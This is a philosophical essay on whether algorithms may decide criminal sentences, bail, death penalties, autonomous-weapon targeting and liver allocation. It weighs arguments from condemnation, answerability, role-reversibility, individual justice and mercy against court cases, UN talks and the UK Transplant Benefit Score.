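Most of the arguments that philosophers give for leaving punishment to people, like the complaint about two-tier justice, do not depend on anyone making a mistake. It helps to test them by assuming that the machine is good at the job, as Isaac Taylor does in *Justice by Algorithm* with two imaginary judges. Judge Judy considers everything relevant to a case and chooses the sentence herself. Judge Joe consults a program called ProTRACTOR and always imposes the sentence it recommends. The program finds the right sentence as reliably as Judy does, so any objection to Joe's practice has to be about something other than the sentences themselves.

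Joe is a person with full authority to disagree, and he signs every sentence, so he would satisfy any rule that required only a human signature. An argument against what he does might support banning machine decisions, banning even machine advice, or merely requiring that a person endorse each result for their own reasons. If the argument applies equally to a $40 parking fine, it doesn't depend on the stakes of sentencing.

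### What it would mean for a machine to sentence well

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, makes the case for letting a program decide. In outline, he argues:

1. A properly designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. There is a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest.
3. So, unless other reasons count against it, courts ought to use the program.

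Thomsen wants people to write the program from a theory of just sentencing, which specifies the facts that matter and how much weight each one gets. He does not want it to learn from past sentences, because he thinks courts already punish too harshly, often dramatically so, and a model trained on their records would repeat the injustice more consistently. Prosecutors would still choose the charge, and a judge would still decide, for example, whether there were mitigating circumstances and enter the answer. The program would then weigh the factors, which he thinks people do badly when there are several.

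Theories of just sentencing disagree, so Thomsen suggests weighting their recommendations by how likely each theory is to be true. In his example, a theory with a 45% chance of being right recommends 30 days in prison, one with a 30% chance recommends 180 days, and one with a 25% chance recommends 135 days. The weighted average is about 101 days. Thomsen links this average to the assumption that each day of deviation from the right sentence is equally bad, whichever theory is right, but on that assumption the best sentence is 135 days. Between 30 and 135 days, each extra day is a mistake if the first theory is right (45%) and an improvement if either of the others is (55%). Beyond 135 days, each extra day has a 70% chance of being a mistake.

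The average of 101 days is the best sentence if the badness of an error grows with the square of its size. If a day too many is twice as bad as a day too few, the best sentence is 30 days, because each further day has a 45% chance of being too many, which counts double, and a 55% chance of being deserved. Thomsen acknowledges that many theories treat excessive punishment as the worse error. Somebody has to choose how to weigh the errors before the program can run, and that choice can move the sentence anywhere from one month to four and a half months, even with the same three theories and the same probabilities.

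Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), doubt that comparing machines with judges makes sense. They call the claim that machines should decide because people decide so badly the "Awful Human Argument". They accept that people are biased, slow and impulsive, but they think a machine makes a different kind of decision, giving more weight to whatever is easy to quantify. In their view, a sentence need not have one correct length. Even a defendant's risk of reoffending isn't fixed, because what happens to him in prison can change it.

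If Solove and Matsumi are right that there is not always a single just sentence, "as accurate as a judge" may have no clear meaning. Thomsen replies that if ethics has no right answers, there can be nothing wrong with using a program either. This reply works against someone who doubts all morality, but Solove and Matsumi still want punishment to be just. Accuracy could still be defined more loosely, as staying within an acceptable range. Most people would agree that twenty years is too much for stealing one car and a ten-dollar fine too little, and a machine could stay within the range as often as a judge does.

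Vincent Chiao, writing in the same volume as Thomsen, would compare computers with current sentencing rather than with an ideal that no court has achieved. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter that answers him, accepts that an incremental improvement can be worth having, but points out that nobody can recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal. It proposes comparing people and machines by how legitimate their sentences are. That seems right, but Chiao's standard is still a useful test of every argument for human judges, because it is not enough that a judge could condemn, explain or show mercy if the judges defendants actually meet rarely do.

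### Condemning someone for a crime

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments from mere penalties such as parking fines. A prison sentence is harsher than a fine, but it also expresses the resentment and disapproval of the people in whose name the court acts. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, likewise thinks that a trial calls someone to answer to his fellow citizens for a wrong. If condemning people is part of a court's job, there is an argument against Judge Joe:

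1. A criminal sentence should condemn the offender on the community's behalf, in proportion to the wrong he did.
2. A sentence condemns only if somebody with standing to speak for the community chose it because of that wrong.
3. Nobody in Joe's courtroom chooses a sentence for that reason.
4. So Joe's sentences, however accurate, do not condemn.

Feinberg thought that a state which leaves a terrible crime unpunished seems to accept it. Taylor focuses more on the victim, whose self-respect may depend on seeing that her community takes her rights seriously. The amount of punishment matters too. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, thought that punishment is a way of telling the criminal "this is how wrong what you did was", and a judge decides how wrong it was when she chooses between a two-year and a six-year sentence.

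Critics of Feinberg object that a public statement could condemn a criminal without imprisoning him. Taylor can accept this, because his argument requires only that the sentencing decision condemn the criminal. Some other purpose, such as preventing crime, can justify imprisonment.

Joe's sentences are not really his, so they do not condemn. If ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have detected in advance, Joe's sentences would be biased even if he was not. It makes sense to ask him why he relies on the program, but he cannot explain why one burglar got four years and another got two. Taylor calls what is missing "attributability", a term from the philosopher Gary Watson. It differs from blame, since people who disagree about whether Joe is to blame for a bad sentence can still agree that he did not choose it.

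A judge who follows advice she does not understand is in much the same position as Joe, so the argument applies to decision aids as well as automated decisions. But Taylor does not think the person in control has to be the judge. The people who design a program can condemn violent burglary in advance by making the program give violent burglars longer sentences. To do so, they need the standing to act for everyone, which a public agency can have but a programmer at a private company who simply despises burglars does not.

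Taylor's principle of "meaningful public control" requires that people acting for the political community keep moral responsibility for every sentence. A private company could still write a sentencing program if its contract let public officials control what the program does. A model that derives its own weights from data is harder to accept, because nobody chose those weights. Taylor thinks such a model might need techniques that show people how it reaches its results.

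It follows, surprisingly, that a fully automated program that a public agency wrote line by line could pass Taylor's test, while sentencing by a judge who defers to COMPAS would probably fail it, because a private company designed COMPAS and keeps its weights secret.

The main dispute is about whether people can condemn someone in advance. The designer of a sentencing program condemns a type of act without knowing who will be tried for it. If someone has to address the condemnation to the defendant in particular, as Duff's picture of a trial suggests, only the judge can do it and Taylor's compromise fails. But English judges already have to sentence every adult murderer to life, whatever they think of the case, and it would be odd to conclude that this sentence expresses no condemnation. Parliament has condemned murder, a jury finds that the defendant committed it, and the judge announces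 the sentence. If that is enough, a sentence can condemn a defendant even when nobody in the courtroom chose it.

The philosopher Tommie Shelby raises a difficulty that affects judges as much as machines. He argues that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may lack the standing to condemn them, and should limit itself to containing violence. He suspects this is true of the United States. If he is right, replacing American judges with machines would remove little legitimate condemnation from sentencing. Taylor answers that public control would still be worth having, because it could make the system's contradictions more apparent.

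The argument does not apply to parking fines, and it gets stronger as crimes get worse, but it depends on blame rather than on how much the defendant loses. A judge who jails the 21-year-old before trial is not supposed to be condemning him, since nobody has convicted him of stealing the car. The argument therefore would not apply to his detention, even if it lasted six months, though it would apply to a $100 fine for a convicted shoplifter. For the same reason, the PSA, which judges use before trial, raises no problem of condemnation.

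### Having someone to answer for the sentence

Someone is answerable for a decision if other people can ask her for reasons and blame her if the reasons are bad. This matters at the bail stage as much as at sentencing. The argument has three steps:

1. A court may take away someone's liberty only for reasons that he can contest and that somebody stands behind.
2. A program can produce text that reads like reasons, but nobody can blame the program or make it defend them.
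3. So a person must stand behind the reasons for every such decision.

Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, defends an especially strict version of this view. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he thinks a court has authority to bind someone only if a human judge has written, and can defend, a justification for that particular case. He argues that a statistical system offers only correlations, however accurate it is overall. He would let machines support judges but not replace them, and his test is whether a person's reasoning still legally decides the case.

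Juries are an awkward example for this argument. Chakravarti writes that a jury's decision symbolises a willingness to bear accountability for punishment, but American and English juries do not explain their verdicts. She also cites the legal scholar James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians' fear of taking on a task they thought belonged to God. On his account, the requirement of unanimity lets the twelve jurors take moral responsibility and "diffuse it among themselves". Juries therefore do poorly on answerability, yet few people consider them illegitimate.

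In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq points out that the state often doesn't explain its decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court usually gives no reason when it declines to hear an appeal, and trial judges overrule objections without explaining in detail. He adds that a machine's decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they chose its purpose, inputs and data. Those reasons may also be harder to manipulate afterwards than a judge's. Thomsen thinks that people, including judges, often give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions, while anyone can check whether a published program applied only its theory.

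But the reasons that people build into a program explain why it treats a *kind* of case in a certain way, and do not address a defendant's claim that the court has the facts wrong. Huq replies that giving everyone a right to human review would help people like Catherine Taylor, who was wrongly denied housing assistance, but would also attract people whom the machine had classified correctly. Suppose 100 people appeal, 20 of them with good cases, and the reviewer believes 80% of those 20 and 20% of the other 80. She corrects 16 errors and makes 16 new ones.

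That is a good reply to someone who wants review for the sake of accuracy, but it does not affect the claim that a court should hear a person out even if doing so changes nothing. Huq doubts this claim too. He thinks that appearing before a hurried official who airs your faults in public, and who may dislike you, can be more humiliating than a decision by a machine. This is plausible for someone who is embarrassed to claim benefits, but less so for someone facing ten years in prison, who would probably accept some embarrassment for a chance to speak. Huq also admits in a footnote that he may have no complete response to the view that the state has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance only if it lets them take part, though he does not find that view compelling.

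The argument from answerability rules out only decisions that nobody endorses. A judge who reads a machine's draft, checks it against the file and adopts its reasoning can answer for the sentence as fully as if she had written the draft herself. Joe can answer only for his choice of program. Drivers with parking fines can reasonably expect an answer too, but a greater loss requires a better answer, so a form letter might be enough for a $40 fine but not for four years in prison.

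### A judge who could be in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend a further requirement, which concerns the relationship between the judge and the defendant. Judgment is role-reversible if the people who judge could themselves end up on trial. A juror who convicts her neighbour of theft lives under the same law as he does, and another jury could one day convict her. Their reasoning is roughly this:

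1. In a democracy, punishment should be a form of self-rule, in which only people who are vulnerable to the power to punish may exercise it.
2. A machine can pass judgment, but no court can put it on trial or send it to prison.
3. So a machine should not judge people, even if it would do so better than they would judge each other.

In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call their reason for wanting vulnerable judges "deontic", meaning that it does not depend on consequences. The argument does not rely on such judges making better decisions, and it is supposed to hold even if machines become demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

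In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversal is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. Democracy could then require role-reversal of human judges but not of machines. One of those ends might be to stop judges from treating defendants in ways they would never accept for themselves. A machine has no privileges of its own to protect, although the people who control it may. To resist this reply, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have to argue that role-reversal matters for its own sake, which is hard to do without simply asserting it.

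Chiao's comparison with actual judges also poses a problem for Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument from role-reversibility. A judge in her sixties with a good salary runs almost no risk of standing trial for stealing a car, and the 21-year-old defendant will probably never sentence anyone. The law allows their roles to be reversed, but that is very unlikely to happen. The argument works better for juries, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat as the paradigm case. But in most American cases, a judge sets bail and chooses the sentence.

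If the argument succeeds, it rules out machine decisions but not machine advice, because a juror who hears the advice could still become a defendant. It also does not obviously rule out Judge Joe, since ProTRACTOR could one day sentence him too. To exclude him, one would have to add Taylor's argument that he isn't really judging.

The premises of the role-reversal argument aren't about the stakes, either. They apply even to parking tickets, since a traffic warden can get one and a machine can't. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez want to keep only "certain spheres of human judgment", so they need some other consideration to pick out those spheres. How much a defendant can lose is an obvious candidate, but then the argument depends on the stakes as well as role-reversal.

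### Treating the defendant as an individual

The 21-year-old's 48% chance of a new arrest is based on other people who had the same PSA score. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) uses "individual justice" to mean assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide it. Applied to sentencing, the argument assumes that a court owes every defendant individual justice and that a statistical model can only generalise from previous cases.

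An obvious reply is that people generalise too. A judge who thinks a young man is a bad risk because he missed a hearing is judging him by what other young men have done. Huq points out that the state relies on statistics about whole populations when it requires people to wear seat belts, and he sees no reason why predictions about bail or parole should be different.

A judge can respond to a fact that nobody expected. None of the PSA's factors records that a defendant missed his hearing because he was in hospital, but a judge can hear about this and decide that it matters. Thomsen answers that every case has infinitely many properties, including the victim's favourite brand of cereal, and that a theory of just sentencing determines which few are relevant. His program could include mitigating circumstances as an input that a judge fills in. That might work well, but it satisfies Binns's demand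 by leaving a person to assess the circumstances of each case.

A large language model that processes the whole file is a more serious challenge to Binns's argument. It does not need a fixed list of inputs, so it might take the hospital stay into account, though it would still be applying patterns from other people's cases.

Generalising is more troubling when a court assigns blame than when it makes a forecast. Huq illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, relies on those odds to believe that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing. If the screen turns out to be another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight.

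A court that convicted people on statistical evidence alone would convict a man whether or not he had committed the crime, so the threat of punishment would give him no reason to obey the law. Huq accepts that such evidence cannot deter, but adds that the state, not the individual, has an interest in deterrence. This seems to overlook a defendant's obvious interest in being able to avoid punishment by not committing crimes.

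His interest is also relevant to risk scores at sentencing. COMPAS gives a higher violence score to someone whose first arrest came early, and nothing he does now can change his age at that arrest. This may be acceptable in a forecast that helps an officer decide how closely to supervise him, but it is much harder to accept as a reason for two more years in prison, even if a human judge adds them after careful thought. The argument therefore limits what courts may use a score for more than it limits who may use one. It also applies equally to small penalties. A city would wrong drivers if it fined them even $40 because cars like theirs usually overstay.

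### Mercy

Mercy means imposing less punishment than the law otherwise would, usually out of compassion. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, that role-reversal makes it easier, and that automating it is impossible even in principle. One reason to think it can't be automated is that a rule can turn mercy into an entitlement. If a program takes a year off the sentence of every defendant with a dying mother, those defendants are entitled to the reduction, and a court that grants it is not being merciful.

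Huq replies that mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision because it is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. He adds that mercy is increasingly rare in criminal justice. He is correct that a defendant cannot demand mercy, but this does not defeat the case for keeping someone who can grant it. The American constitution, for example, gives the president the power to issue pardons even though no prisoner has a right to one.

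But a person can show mercy without choosing the original sentence. A machine could set the sentence, and a judge could have the power to reduce it but not increase it. Huq himself notes that officials will sometimes be able to show mercy after an algorithm has classified someone. So the argument rules out only automated decisions that nobody can soften.

Mercy also tends to be uneven. In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The decision allowed judges to be harsher as well as kinder, so these changes can't be attributed to mercy alone. But even judges who could only reduce sentences might do so mostly for defendants who reminded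 them of their own children.

Solove and Matsumi see some value in inconsistency. They argue that a bias does less harm when people apply it only sometimes than when a machine applies it every time, and that varied decisions may reflect a society's ambivalence about an issue. This may be true across thousands of cases, but it doesn't help a defendant who is assigned a biased or unusually harsh judge.

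The argument from mercy depends more directly on the stakes than the arguments from condemnation and role-reversal do. Most drivers would soon forget that a $40 fine was waived, but sparing someone ten years in prison can let him see his children grow up.

### Judges as a brake on harsh laws

Human discretion also has effects beyond the individual case, and Huq concedes that some are valuable. It can slow the state down, because each use of power takes somebody's time. It can let the law develop as judges meet new situations, and it keeps lawmakers from fully defining the law in advance. He does not think these benefits justify an individual right, since other institutions could provide them and defendants acting one at a time would not reliably secure them.

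He tentatively proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would at least require that a program not rely on flawed training data and that it meet common industry standards. He leaves most of the details for later work. Because he excludes morally charged decisions, the right would apply more naturally to forecasts for bail and parole than to the choice of a sentence. Even this exclusion depends on what machines can do, since it would lapse if it became possible "to settle morals by machine".

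Thomsen defends automated sentencing in principle but doubts that anyone should try it. He worries about penal populism, in which politicians appeal to the punitive attitudes of a public that knows little about punishment. He thinks this has driven sentences up for decades in some societies, perhaps many, while judges have used their discretion to soften the effect. A government under the same pressure would probably write a program at least as harsh as its current laws, and no judge would be left to moderate it. Actual sentences would then rise even if the official theory of sentencing stayed the same.

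This is a reason to keep judges, but it does not show that only a person may punish. The argument depends on local politics, and it would favour the machine where elected judges were harsher than the legislature. It is compatible with machine advice, as long as judges feel free to ignore it. It also matters more as sentences get longer, because judges have more harshness to remove.

Thomsen's worry conflicts with Taylor's principle of public control. Taylor wants whoever controls a sentencing program to follow the political community's values, so that its sentences condemn on behalf of everyone. Thomsen fears the sentences those values would produce. If most voters wanted every burglar to get ten years, a program under perfect public control might impose ten years, and a judge who imposed three would be defying the community to be just. Someone who wants human judges for both reasons has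 to decide whether a judge should speak for the public or restrain it.

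## Arguments that only a person may decide who dies

The power to soften a harsh law matters most when the law prescribes death. American constitutional law guarantees that someone has this power in capital cases, but generally not when an adult faces prison. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference in two decisions. Neither involved a machine, so applying them to automated sentencing takes some argument.

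### When the law fixes the sentence

James Tyrone Woodson waited in a car outside a North Carolina shop while two other men robbed it and one of them shot the cashier dead. He said that Luby Waxton, one of the robbers, had forced him to come by threatening to kill him. Prosecutors let Leonard Tucker, who had gone inside with Waxton, plead guilty to lesser offences, and he got at most 30 years. Woodson insisted that he was innocent, and a jury convicted him of first-degree murder. State law at the time made the death sentence mandatory for that crime.

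In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that sentence. Four years earlier, the Court had rejected laws that let juries choose death without standards, and North Carolina had responded by taking the choice away from juries. On the day it decided Woodson's case, the Court upheld laws in Georgia, Florida and Texas that guided the choice. A state could therefore give jurors something like a decision aid but could not automate the decision.

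The three justices who wrote the main opinion had a practical reason for this. When American states made death sentences automatic, jurors often refused to convict people who were plainly guilty. In 1949 a North Carolina commission reported that this happened "quite frequently". Jurors were using the verdict to decide who would be spared, with no standards to guide them and no court able to check how they chose. A program that fixed the sentence on conviction would give jurors the same reason to refuse to convict. Its sentences would look consistent, but whether a guilty defendant was convicted could depend on whether the jurors were willing to accept the sentence that followed.

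The justices also thought that a court must consider a person's character, record and circumstances before sentencing him to death. Otherwise it treats murderers as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass" and leaves no room for compassion. They accepted that for prison sentences this individual attention is usually just good policy, but they thought death was different in kind. In their view it differs more from life imprisonment than a 100-year term differs from a term of a year or two, so the need for a reliable decision is greater.

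Justice Rehnquist dissented. The three justices understood him to argue that if execution is not always too cruel a punishment for murder, it must be acceptable for any murderer. They replied that this does not follow. As Woodson's own case shows, a man who fires a gun at a cashier and a man who sits outside under threat can be guilty of the same crime without deserving the same punishment.

The demand for reliability is a difficulty-based reason, even though the stakes determine how much reliability is enough. A program would satisfy it by identifying the murderers who deserve death more reliably than juries do. The demand for individual consideration is stake-based, and a points table would fail it because the table would leave out facts such as that a defendant was threatened on the way to the robbery. A large language model that read the whole file, as some have in experiments on death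 sentences, would at least receive that fact. *Woodson* rules out a crude formula more clearly than it rules out a machine, because the justices objected to what North Carolina's procedure left out and did not have to decide whether something incapable of compassion can "consider" a reason for compassion.

### Telling jurors that someone else decides

Bobby Caldwell killed the owner of a small Mississippi grocery shop while robbing it. His lawyers told the jurors that they would decide whether he lived or died. The prosecutor called this unfair, because the state supreme court would automatically review a death sentence, and the judge agreed that jurors should know about the review. The jury sentenced him to death, and the state supreme court then split 4–4, which left the sentence in place.

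In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court vacated it. A state may not execute someone on the decision of a jury that it has led to believe the responsibility lies elsewhere. The Court gave four reasons to expect such a jury to lean towards death:

- The reviewing judges never see the defendant, and they start by presuming that the jury was right. As the dissenters in Mississippi put it, "There is no appellate mercy."
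- Jurors who do not think he should die may vote for death anyway to express disapproval, trusting the judges to correct them.
- Nobody reviews a life sentence, so a jury that wants to pass the decision on can do so only by choosing death.
- The idea is tempting. Jurors face an unfamiliar and horrible choice, and many would like to believe that eminent judges will make it for them.

If a jury and a reviewing court each rely on the other, a person could be executed without anyone having decided that the execution was right. Suppose a jury that feels responsible wrongly chooses death in 10 of 100 cases, and a court that looks at each case afresh catches half of those mistakes, leaving five. If the jury takes less care because the court will check, and the court defers because the jury has decided, the jury might make 20 mistakes and the court might catch two. That would leave 18 mistakes, compared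 with 10 if the responsible jury's decisions had not been reviewed.

The same thing could happen with a program in place of the court. Jurors who confirm its recommendation of death could feel that the program had really decided, while its designers maintain that the jury made the final decision. Isaac Taylor's Judge Joe already shows part of this problem, since he imposes whatever sentence his program recommends. *Caldwell* forbids the state from encouraging jurors to hand their responsibility to someone who will not exercise it, but it doesn't forbid people from sharing responsibility, as twelve jurors do when each of them has to agree.

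Justice O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, took a narrower view. She objected to the prosecutor's remarks because they were misleading, and she thought the Constitution allowed accurate instructions about what happens after sentencing. On her view, a state could probably tell jurors about a program if it described the program's role and limits truthfully. But even a true statement that the program has a better record than juries could tempt a nervous juror to rely on it instead of thinking the case through.

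Much of *Caldwell* depends on the psychological claim that people choose death too readily when they feel less responsible for it. The Court inferred this from the jurors' situation and did not test it. If machine advice made jurors more careful, most of the four reasons would lose their force, but the objection to a death sentence that nobody decided on would remain.

### Weapons that select their own targets

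An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations expert group on these weapons, describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A drone that a pilot steers and fires by remote control is not an autonomous weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

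Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected in a 2013 report and later articles that such weapons offend human dignity. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that the law already implies a duty not to hand over decisions to kill, much as due process implies a human judge. Their arguments have a common core:

1. Nobody may deliberately kill a person unless someone has considered whether there is good enough reason to kill him in those circumstances.
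2. A machine can match a person to a description, but it does not understand what it means to end a life, so it cannot consider this.
3. So a machine that selects a person and kills him wrongs him, even if a soldier would have fired too.

This argument is close to the *Woodson* justices' complaint about treating people as a faceless mass, but it is harder to make about war. Soldiers may lawfully shoot an enemy because he is an enemy soldier, without considering his character or whether he wanted to fight. Requiring the side that uses a machine to consider each person individually would demand more of it than the law demands of an infantryman.

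Defenders of the argument can answer that an infantryman can at least hold his fire. Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, once had a German soldier in his sights who was taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. The story shows that people can be moved by an enemy's humanity. It also resembles *Caldwell* on a small scale, because Graves escaped an awful decision by passing it to somebody else.

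Existing weapons also kill without judgment at the moment of harm. An artillery shell will still hit a yard that a child has just walked into. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Predictability seems to be the relevant difference, but it is a difference of degree. A gunner who shells a particular house has judged that target. A commander who sends out a weapon to attack any armoured vehicle within 100 square kilometres over three days has judged only a type of target, much as the designers of Taylor's sentencing program condemn a type of crime. If the commander limits the weapon to one field for ten minutes, she knows nearly as much as the gunner. The dignity argument therefore supports tight limits on where, how long and against what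 a weapon may operate more clearly than it supports requiring a person to fire every shot.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2010 that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain, and it would not act out of revenge. Those laws require an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, all of which tired, frightened people do badly. But Arkin's claim was about future robots, and a machine that recognises tanks well may still be bad at judging whether destroying one justifies the risk to civilians nearby.

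Suppose, though, that he is right, and that soldiers would mistakenly kill ten civilians in a campaign where machines would kill four. A ban would then result in six more deaths. A civilian who didn't know whether she would be among the ten would surely choose the machines, and it is hard to see how her dignity requires a greater chance of dying. Heyns insisted that we must still ask whether machines should make such decisions, even if they could make them correctly. That question has more force for the people a weapon is meant to kill than for those it kills by accident.

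### Who is to blame when the machine kills wrongly

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what they can foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have foreseen, so there may be nobody to hold responsible for them.

Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody may fight a war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could make choices they did not foresee. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using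 such a weapon is wrong because nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also lists weaker accountability among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

An obvious reply is that the commander remains responsible, because she knew the weapon was unpredictable and launched it anyway. This works well if taking the risk was reckless. But if she had good evidence that the weapon would cause a massacre once in a million flights, she is responsible for accepting a small risk, which is not the same as being responsible for a massacre. Nobody may be to blame, either, when a guided missile's fin jams and it hits a school, yet few people conclude from this that guided missiles are impermissible. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent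 Müller made a similar comparison with engineering, where society decides what failure rate it will tolerate in a bridge and blames someone if the bridge doesn't meet that standard.

The gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow suggests, but using a machine still removes one person who could be held responsible. If a soldier shoots prisoners, a court can try the soldier and perhaps the officer who failed to stop him, but if a machine does it, the court is left with the officer and with companies that will say they met the specification. A state could fix part of this by naming in advance one officer to answer for each weapon, but she would need the power to refuse to launch it, or she would be there only to take the blame.

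### What governments have agreed about these weapons

After more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, governments accept that people must have some control over them but disagree about how much and whether to make it binding. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text in September. In the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the expert group's chairman summarises the text as requiring control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on this requirement for explaining why human judgment is necessary to uphold the laws of war.

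In both statements, human judgment is a means of obeying the law, so if Arkin's robots obeyed the law better without it, this justification would no longer hold. Panama regretted that the text left out ethical considerations and guidance on applying human judgment in practice. Russia wanted each state to decide how to exercise control. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. That ban fits a stake-based reason much better.

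In November a review conference extended the UN talks on regulating autonomous weapons by two years. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the conference did not settle the disagreement.

American policy is no stricter. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current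 models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His objection to the weapons was based on difficulty, though press coverage could easily give the impression that he opposed them on principle.

### A formula that decides who gets a liver

In a statement in the Los Angeles Times, the ICRC urges states never to let machines make life-and-death decisions. Taken literally, that would forbid British hospitals from using a formula to decide which patient is offered a liver from a deceased adult donor, as they have usually done since 2018.

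The formula, called the Transplant Benefit Score, uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. From these it estimates how many days the patient would live over the next five years with this liver, and how many without it:

benefit = expected days alive with the transplant − expected days alive without it.

The patient with the largest difference is offered the liver. Patients who will die within days without a transplant are exempt from the formula and come first. Doctors decide who joins the waiting list and supply the measurements. They may turn down a liver that seems wrong for their patient, but they may not give it to another patient they think more deserving. Under the earlier system, livers often went to a transplant centre, whose doctors chose among their own patients.

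Attia and colleagues reported in a 2024 modelling study that the score ranks older patients above younger ones. The same year, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues blamed much of this on the five-year limit. In a hypothetical case, a man of 62 would live 500 of the next 1,826 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, a benefit of 1,100 days. A woman of 28 would live 1,100 days without one and 1,700 with one, a benefit of 600 days, so the liver goes to him. If the transplant would eventually give him ten more years and her thirty, a formula that counted whole lifetimes would give it to her.

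This serious fault could lead to her death. But it is a reason to improve the formula, and perhaps to give patients a quicker way to challenge it. The critics did not show that doctors choosing freely would do better. Defenders of the score also cannot reject the comparison with weapons by pointing out that people wrote the formula, since people also write the software in a weapon.

Four features might explain why people accept the score but recoil from a machine that executes or shoots someone. The table compares these cases with the automated defibrillator, which acts before any doctor could arrive.

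| Case | Does someone intend a death? | Does the decision blame the person? | Do others need the same resource? | Is there time for a person to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Autonomous attack on soldiers | yes | no | no | sometimes |
| Offer of a liver | no | no | yes | yes |
| Defibrillator | no | no | no | no |

Time pressure can explain why people accept automated defibrillators, but not why they accept automated liver allocation, because a panel of doctors could rank the patients in the hours available. Blame is part of the objection to automated executions, but it cannot explain the objection to autonomous weapons, since an enemy conscript may have done nothing wrong. Intent to kill fits all four cases best, and it also fits the case of warship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Warships have long carried these guns, and sailors'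 lives depend on them, yet they have caused far less protest than weapons that target people.

Four or five cases can't prove that intent matters, and one variation suggests that intent isn't the only thing that matters. If a hospital used a formula to move a ventilator from one patient to another, nobody would intend the first patient's death, yet many people would want a doctor to decide. Taking away what keeps someone alive seems worse than failing to provide it.

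Competing claims also matter because they change what human discretion can do. A jury can spare a murderer out of compassion without condemning anyone else, but a doctor who moves the 28-year-old up the list because her story touched him takes the liver from the 62-year-old man, whom he may never have met.

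## What laws, courts and AI developers require

From 1987 to 2005, American federal judges had to sentence within a range set by a table, and they could depart from that range only in unusual cases. This period shows how a legal system treated sentencing by rule before AI was a concern.

Newer rules mainly ban machine decisions, require a person to review them, or allow judges to see a score if it comes with warnings. A rule is good evidence of what an institution permits but weak evidence that its choice was sound, since a legislature can ban a useful tool or approve a bad one. It helps to ask whether the reason for each rule would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes than judges.

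### A sentencing table that bound judges

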